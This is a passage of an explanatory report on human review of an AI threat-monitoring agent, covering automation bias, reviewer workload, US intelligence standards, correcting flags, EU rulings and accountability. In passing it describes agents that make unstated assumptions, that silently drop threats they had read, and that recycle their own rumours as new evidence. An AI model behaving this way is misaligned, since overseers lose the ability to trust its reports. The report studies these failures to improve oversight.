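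The second comparison is demanding because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and chance makes the winner look slightly better than it is. A city team wouldn't know in advance whether to rely on the officer or the agent. Results also varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did most of the selecting and reading of the 420 papers, with small human checks. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

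Average performance can be a poor guide when the reviewer's job is to catch rare errors. Suppose the agent makes the wrong judgement in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overturns a share *d* of the agent's correct judgements. Review improves accuracy only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*d*

In this example, a reviewer corrects 39% of the agent's errors (*c*), the rate in the programming experiment, and wrongly changes 2% of its correct judgements (*d*), an invented figure. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, review raises its accuracy by about 6 percentage points. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer lowers its accuracy by about 1.6 points, because they introduce more errors than they correct.

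In the second case, the reviewer spoils about five correct judgements for every error caught. Review is still worthwhile if missing an error would be more than five times as bad as spoiling a correct judgement, as missing a real threat easily would be. But *c* probably falls as errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

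### Testing the usual remedies

Having the AI explain itself, a common suggestion, could make people worse at catching its mistakes. In AutoAnalysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, though this is a correlation across experiments. Explanations can raise average scores simply by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, and those people would then also follow it when it is wrong.

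Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with linked citations, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the formats, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

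The researchers then built the checklist into a new display and tested it against the standard log in the GPT-5 experiment. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the standard log. Participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the standard log. The main benefit was speed, since participants took 230 seconds to find an error instead of 271.

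*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the trader's original post makes checking easier, but a paragraph about why the trader seems dangerous doesn't.

Confidence displays have a similar weakness. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Giving more weight to tested advisers is sensible in principle, but it couldn't help the cadets because the researchers had randomised which recommendations were right. An agent's confidence score is equally unhelpful if it is about the same for right and wrong judgements, as it was for the small relevance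 models described earlier.

Forming a view before seeing the machine's is more promising. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but doesn't say by how much. It doesn't fully prevent the problem, because everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and some still switched to wrong answers. At the festival, the officer could read the original post and write down a rating before seeing the agent's score. The team could then count how often officers abandon a correct rating after seeing the score, a measure of automation bias that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also describes.

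Another option is forced disagreement, where someone must argue against the agent's conclusion. None of these trials measured its effect on reviewers, but Dissanayake and colleagues ran a related test. In two of their six tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When the next task had a hidden defect, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and overall catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost the same (39% and 40%). But if people's doubt fades that quickly, a standard warning on all 108 alerts probably won't help much.

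Evidence that training helps people catch errors is encouraging but indirect. Participants in the programming experiment caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. Everyone got this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement. Participants were just as overconfident in the second round as in the first.

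Knowing the subject seems to help people catch errors more than knowing the tool does. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues for teaching analysts the basics of AI but doesn't test whether this helps them catch errors.

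The argument for rotating staff comes from older research on people who watch for rare signals. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the finding that they detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Replacing a tired officer should therefore help, but none of the trials here measured by how much. The new officer may also lack context and mistake a harmless remark for a threat, for example by not knowing that the person who promised to "blow the roof off" is a drummer.

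The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The festival team should therefore test any remedy on its own officers, for instance by letting some of the planted test posts reach them as alerts.

### How many alerts one officer can check

The 72-hour watch has nine eight-hour shifts. Suppose one officer is on duty at a time, with six hours per shift for alerts and two for breaks, handovers and other work. The alert counts below come from the invented thresholds used earlier.

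| Alert threshold | Alerts in 72 hours | Alerts per shift | Time available per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25 | 3 | 130 minutes |
| 70 | 108 | 12 | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 509 | 57 | 6.4 minutes |
| 30 | 2,010 | 223 | 1.6 minutes |

In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably time spent fixing the defect. If a proper check of an alert also takes about 10.8 minutes, the officer can do 33 per shift. At a threshold of 50, the officer would have to rush nearly every check.

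Even 12 alerts per shift is too many for full threat assessments, because they take 2.75 hours each and the officer could complete only two. Averages also hide busy periods. Most of Saturday's alerts might arrive in the two hours before the headline act. Time pressure doesn't always increase automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as mixed, but nobody can open the original post, check the account and phone the organisers in 1.6 minutes.

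Approval becomes a formality when officers decide too quickly to have read the evidence. If this happened at the festival, officers would probably dismiss alerts without reading them. An officer who did this with every alert would be right 93% of the time and always have an empty queue. The team could detect this by comparing the time the officer opened each saved page with the time of the decision.

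Some organisations may already do little review. According to The Cipher Brief, some AI-generated intelligence products now reach senior US policymakers "with minimal human involvement".

### Before, during or after the search

People can approve an agent's action before it happens, step in during the search, or review the work afterwards. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let 12 people edit the agent's plan, take over its browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed tasks ended with a wrong result.

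In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. When it couldn't find the youth price, it sometimes estimated it. It did this for six participants, three of whom noticed, but none of those three worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affected the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Most participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, so constant supervision isn't a realistic safeguard.

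Human approval before action is most useful when a mistake would hurt someone. It can stop an unjustified police visit to the trader, but it can't help with a threat that never triggered an alert.

Stepping in during the search can help with those threats while there is still time. At the start of each shift, the officer could spend ten minutes reading the list of sites and queries, and might notice that the agent has spent the night on one forum. Stepping in early also lets people refine the goal. Several participants in the study changed what they wanted after seeing partial results, and the festival team may not know what it means by "credible" until it has read the first few alerts.

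Reviewing a search afterwards is too late to stop an attack, but it gives people time to look for patterns and sample what the agent discarded. For the festival, it is probably best to require approval for anything that affects a named person, schedule brief checks of the search during each shift, and leave slower checks until afterwards.

### Whether analysts lose the skill to judge a search

If intelligence is delegation, as Martin argues, a mayor can use an analyst's report without knowing how to search a forum. The analyst, though, must be able to tell a good search from a bad one, a skill analysts have traditionally learned by doing searches. Junior analysts also learn by defending their drafts to senior colleagues, which they may do less if an agent writes the drafts.

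The programming experiment suggests that losing this skill would matter, since the better programmers caught more defects. In interviews before the experiment, one person who used AI regularly complained that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

People who often delegated work to agents were no worse at catching defects than people who rarely did, which is some evidence against the worry. The improvement between rounds also suggests that people can learn to review, at least if someone tells them what they missed. But the experiment didn't follow anyone over months or years, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish what happens to skills in the long run. It is therefore still unknown whether intelligence analysts lose the ability to judge a search.

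The festival team could easily keep its analysts in practice by having each one occasionally do a shift's search by hand, without seeing the agent's results. This would also provide the independent second search that the team needs anyway. Including planted posts in these searches would show whether the analysts' skill is declining.

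## How a judgement can be contested, and who answers for it

An officer who catches one of the agent's errors can dismiss the alert, but by then a copy may be in a police file, and the trader may not know that the file exists. An analyst, the trader or an outside overseer might each want to challenge the score of 85, and each needs something different to do it:

| Challenger | What they must be able to see | Who can change the result | What happens to reports already sent |
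|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who disagrees | The saved pages, the search log and the discarded posts | The analyst's managers | The team withdraws or reissues them, if it knows who has them |
| Person flagged | That the flag exists, the facts behind it and how they affected the score | The body that holds the record, or a regulator or court | Some laws make the record holder tell everyone who received them |
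| Outside overseer | The criteria, the error rates and a sample of real cases | Inspectors can usually only recommend changes, while courts can order them | A court can order a body to correct or delete a whole set of records |

### Testing an alert against the US standards

US intelligence analysts can base an objection on two official directives. One of them, Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for analytic work. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces these standards to a law that Congress passed after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The directive doesn't cover purely law enforcement information or bind cities, but a city can choose to follow it.

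Suppose the festival agent sends this alert: "High confidence that a food trader is planning to set fire to the generators on Saturday. Risk: 85." The alert links to the forum thread and includes a photo of the trader's van.

| Standard | How the alert does |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | Fails: the evidence for the vehicle pass is a photo from last year, and the alert doesn't mention this |
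| Explain the uncertainty | Fails: 85 isn't a probability, and nothing explains what would change it |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Fails: it presents "planning" as a fact |
| Consider alternatives | Fails: it leaves out the freezer |
| Be relevant to the reader | Passes: it names a target and a day |
| Argue clearly and acknowledge contrary evidence | Half passes: the message is clear, but food traders often ask about fuel |
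| Explain changes from earlier judgements | Fails: yesterday's score was 40 |
| Be accurate | Nobody knows yet, but the claim is specific enough to check later |
| Use pictures where they help | Doubtful: the photo shows the van, but not when it was there |

Directive 203 also gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for probability. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "remote" means 1–5%. The earlier estimate for the trader, 0.5%, is below the scale. An officer who read "remote" would probably ignore the alert, although a 0.5% chance was high enough to justify an analyst's time. For rare threats, the alert should give a number as well as a word.

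ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the most original usable source for each claim that relies on a source, give its author and date, and describe anything that affects its reliability. The agent's link to the thread doesn't meet this standard, because the alert omits when the trader posted and whether the account is really the trader's. If a cited web page might change, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year. In an emergency, analysts can send a report first and add the sources within 30 days, which would be too late for a three-day festival.

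An agent's report could meet these sourcing rules even if its search was poor, and the reader might not notice. Directive 206 allows extra references for background, but not if their only purpose is to show how widely the analyst searched. This keeps reference lists short, but a reader can't tell from the citations that the agent never entered the chat group. Under Directive 203, analysts should identify critical gaps, so the report should list the unchecked sites in its text.

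Neither directive was written with AI agents in mind. Pangea Research notes that the two directives don't tell analysts how to cite a social media post or document their use of an AI tool. In December 2024, ODNI signed a more detailed standard for citing public and commercial data, including AI services, according to Federal News Network.

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards. In one example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and revise its conclusion if a later report shows that someone else was driving. By the same logic, the festival agent should quote the question about refuelling before it describes that question as planning.

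McMahon also proposed adding a rule to Directive 203 that analysts must rely on their own judgement when they use generative AI. ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), partly meets this proposal. It requires that staff be able to challenge and reject what AI produces, and that agencies normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Without such a label, an analyst might not know that AI had written the report they were disputing.

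### Where a dissenting analyst can go

An analyst who can't persuade a manager takes the complaint first to a designated office in their own agency. If that fails, or if the analyst doubts the office will keep the matter confidential, they can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds. The Ombuds can arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry into bias or political pressure. But Directive 203 doesn't give the Ombuds power to rewrite a report, so the original conclusion can stand even if the Ombuds agrees with the analyst.

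Analysts can also put a disagreement in the report itself. Directive 203 requires them to bring significant differences, such as those between two agencies, to readers' attention. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded that it didn't find the evidence for a revived nuclear programme compelling. The dissent didn't change the main conclusion, but readers could see it, and it later proved right.

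The festival team could do the same on a smaller scale. If the night officer thinks the trader is harmless and the day officer doesn't, the alert should include both views and the reasons for them.

### Following a correction to every report

Sourcing rules help readers trace a report back to its sources. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) adds that this helps them decide quickly whether they can reuse the material. A correction to a source must also reach every report that used it.

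In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi source was a fabricator, but it didn't recall the source's reports. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the fabricated claims had still reached the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq and the secretary of state's 2003 speech to the United Nations.

At the festival, suppose the agent sends its alert about the trader on Thursday at noon. On Friday morning, the organisers confirm that the trader has a new pitch and needs power for a freezer. By then, the alert has spread:

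| Where the flag went | What has to change | How the correction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own log | Someone marks the alert as withdrawn and adds the reason | Someone deletes it instead, and nobody can learn from the mistake |
| The police file on the trader | Police correct or delete the entry | Police keep it because the city, not the police, made the judgement |
| The organisers' gate list | The organisers restore the vehicle pass | Gate staff are using a printed copy |
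| A regional police briefing | Its author reissues it | The author paraphrased the alert and didn't cite it |
| The agent's memory | The team removes the score and any click that confirmed it | The agent finds the briefing and treats it as new evidence |

The last failure is specific to automated systems. An analyst would probably recognise their own rumour when it came back in a briefing, but an agent might count the briefing as a second source and raise the score again.

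To prevent most of these failures, the team could give each alert a permanent number and ask everyone who uses the alert to cite that number. Software could then list every report that depends on, say, alert 61. Whoever wrote each report would withdraw it if it relied on that alert alone, or reassess it if it had other evidence. The team should also contact every known recipient directly. If it instead relies on each recipient to tell the next, and each does so 90% of the time, a copy three steps away has only a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of being corrected.

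Some laws require part of this. 28 CFR Part 23, the US regulation on criminal intelligence databases, requires agencies to destroy misleading information and tell the agencies that received it about corrections. Under the EU and UK versions of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

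### Three EU rulings on automated judgements

The Court of Justice of the European Union has given people flagged by software some of their strongest rights, although only one of its three main rulings on the subject concerns security.

**Passenger records (C-817/19, June 2022).** A Belgian human rights group challenged the airline passenger screening system described earlier. The court upheld the system but restricted it to terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. Officials must set the screening criteria in advance, and the criteria must be non-discriminatory and include evidence of innocence as well as guilt. A person must review every match individually.

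The court also ruled out self-learning software that can change its criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. One reason was that people can't effectively challenge a match if nobody can explain what produced it. The ruling covers only passenger screening, but an agent that sets its own criteria for what is "credible", or a filter that learns from analysts' clicks, would have difficulty meeting the same standard.

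Authorities don't have to reveal the criteria to a passenger straight away, but the passenger must be able to understand the system well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge can examine the criteria and all the evidence. The passenger can too, except where state security is at risk.

**Credit scores (C-634/21, December 2023).** A bank in Germany refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. The court held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it. Before the ruling, it seemed that neither SCHUFA, which only produced the score, nor the bank, which made the lending decision, had to explain the result. A scorer in that position now needs a legal basis for automated decisions and must offer safeguards,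 such as human review and a chance to contest the result.

This reasoning could apply to a vendor whose threat scores a city follows almost automatically. But police work in the EU comes under a separate directive, which the court wasn't interpreting. It is also harder to call the score the decision if an officer reads the evidence and reaches an independent view, rather than approving every alert within seconds.

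**Explanations (C-203/22, February 2025).** An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to learn the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because the customer has to understand the explanation. It might be enough to describe how a change in the customer's personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

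A useful explanation for the trader might be that the score would have been 30 without the refuelling question. The team could get that figure by rescoring the file without the question, which would be safer than copying the agent's stated reasons.

### When nobody tells the person

People can use any of these rights only if they know there is something to contest. A bank tells a loan applicant that it has refused the loan. But if police secretly watch the trader for a weekend and take no further action, the trader receives no letter to answer or decision to appeal, and has no reason to ask for an explanation.

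Courts can make it harder to contest a judgement. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged a US surveillance law. They needed secret information to show that the government would intercept their communications, and the US Supreme Court dismissed their challenge because they couldn't show it.

Telling people afterwards is the most direct remedy, and the festival team could do it once an investigation has closed. It might write to everyone whose name it passed to the police, though a letter could also warn someone who really was planning an attack. Where notice is too risky, several substitutes exist:

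- Under EU police data rules, people can ask a regulator to check their file for them. The regulator may confirm only that it has made the necessary checks.
- The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about covert surveillance from people who can't prove that anyone watched them. It can order the destruction of records, but it may not tell an unsuccessful complainant whether there was any surveillance.
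- ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a US redress procedure for signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages. People in approved countries can complain without proving that an agency collected their data. The procedure doesn't help someone whom an agent flagged from public posts.

People have to suspect something before they use any of these. A regular outside review of randomly chosen flags doesn't depend on suspicion, and neither does an automatic expiry date, which would remove the trader's flag even if nobody complained.

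### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A score built from the trader's angry posts and lost pitch could fall under the ban if police used it to predict a crime. A verified theft of gas canisters would be the kind of fact the exception requires.

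The act classes many other police systems as high-risk, including those that assess the reliability of evidence or profile people during an investigation. It does the same for migration systems that assess whether a traveller is a security risk or help officials to examine visa and asylum applications. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The act mentions automation bias, but people who can override a system may still not notice when they should. Users must keep the system's logs for at least six months. People whom a decision significantly affects will be able to ask for an explanation, with exceptions.

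These high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses with a later deadline, and warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

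The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It would therefore cover a police force's festival agent but not the same software run by a spy agency. A person flagged by the software can't easily find out which rules apply, because authorities register police and migration systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

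### The US and UK in late 2026

In the US, the strongest federal rules on paper don't bind the intelligence agencies. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It presumes that AI is high-impact if police base decisions mainly on its social media monitoring or its assessments of individuals. It also lists AI that "silently declines to take an action" as a possible source of risk, which would cover the festival agent dropping two threats it had read. But the memorandum only encourages intelligence agencies to follow these practices, and other agencies can waive them if following them would seriously obstruct critical operations.

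Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. Later that month, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses. The State Department had two such uses left and gave no information about an appeal process for either. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, which do much of the federal government's threat assessment, had posted no update, though they may have done so since.

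For national security, the main document is now the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster, forbids using it for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and makes agency heads accountable for following the law. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so the trader couldn't sue an agency for breaking it.

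In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that the memorandum replaced an earlier one whose framework banned some uses and set minimum safeguards for others. EPIC campaigns for privacy, but it accurately describes what the new text leaves out. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy and a classified annex, so some safeguards may exist elsewhere, though the public can't check the annex.

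Directive 505 bases its risk assessments on the framework that the White House has rescinded, so it is unclear how much of that part of the directive still works. An analyst's right to reject AI findings doesn't depend on the framework, so it should be safer.

The UK has no general AI act. Since February 2026, its amended data protection law has let organisations make significant decisions by software alone in more situations than before. They must tell the person affected, consider their objections, and provide human review if asked. Police can skip some of these steps when, for example, following them would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. If a council uses the festival agent and an officer is meaningfully involved in the decision, the law treats it as a human decision, and the safeguards for automated decisions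 don't apply. The trader would still have the ordinary rights to see and correct their personal data, subject to exceptions for crime and security.

### What can stay secret

Agencies have good reasons to withhold some of their methods. If the festival team published its list of sites and its alert threshold, an attacker could avoid those sites and stay below the threshold, and a hoaxer could set off alerts at will. Some details could also expose an informant or reveal a vendor's trade secrets. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* promises "appropriate transparency" about AI methods, which leaves agencies to decide what is appropriate.

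Secrecy protects bad methods as well as good ones. Directive 505 requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, but guarantees only that their own staff can review the results. ODNI's civil liberties officer reports to ODNI's own director on AI oversight at least once a year. Internal auditors can be thorough and honest, but people outside the agency can't tell whether they were.

Security-cleared reviewers are one answer. In some closed UK hearings, cleared lawyers called special advocates represent a person who can't see the secret evidence. The advocates generally can't discuss the evidence with that person once they have read it. This is a serious weakness in cases like the trader's, because the advocate might never learn about the freezer.

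Inspectors can look for patterns instead. With access to the logs, they could plant test posts, sample the items the agent discarded and compare false positive rates between groups, without publishing any of the material. McMahon suggests involving outsiders even earlier, through two committees that include academics and business representatives. One would describe how agencies might use an AI tool, and the other would work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

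Published error rates would help people who will never get a clearance. Some rates would also help attackers much more than others. If a city reveals that its agent misses 60% of threats in Portuguese, attackers learn which language to use, but they learn almost nothing from hearing that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. The city could publish false positive rates for different groups and show detailed recall figures only to inspectors.

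Overseers also need records to inspect. In its guidance on freedom of information requests, the National Archives says an agency may decide to keep the prompts it used to direct an AI search, as evidence of how it searched. The same reasoning supports keeping the festival agent's goal and queries.

### Who answers for the mistake

Suppose police visit the trader at home, and the flag turns out to be wrong. The vendor had updated the model without telling anyone, and the new version scored angry posts higher. The city had set the threshold and assigned one officer to each shift. The officer had approved the alert without opening the forum thread.

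Official US documents place responsibility on people and agencies. Under Directive 505, intelligence staff remain accountable for conclusions they reach with AI. The White House memorandum holds agency heads accountable for legality, and OMB requires a named official to sign for the risk of each high-impact use. These rules prevent anyone from blaming the software, but they don't settle how staff, agency heads and named officials should share the blame.

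A fair test of blame is what each party could have prevented with the time and information they had. At a threshold of 70, the officer had time to open the thread and should have done so. At a threshold of 30, the officer would have had under two minutes per alert, and most of the blame would fall on whoever chose that threshold. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

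The vendor should answer for the unannounced update and for any faults it knew about and hid. But the city chose to rely on a system that someone else could change. The White House memorandum tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that can refuse an update has less excuse if one goes wrong. Lack of access to the model doesn't excuse skipping tests either, since OMB tells agencies in that position to query the system and examine its answers.

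When such cases reach court, the public body often pays. Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 for the wrongful arrest that followed a face recognition match. In the EU, new product liability rules will make it easier to claim against vendors of software sold from 9 December 2026. The rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so the trader couldn't claim under them for a police visit that caused only embarrassment in front of the neighbours.

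The city can simplify these disputes by arranging, before the festival starts, to record who wrote the goal, who chose the threshold, who accepted the last model update and who approved each alert. The contract should require the vendor to hand over its version history whenever someone contests a score.
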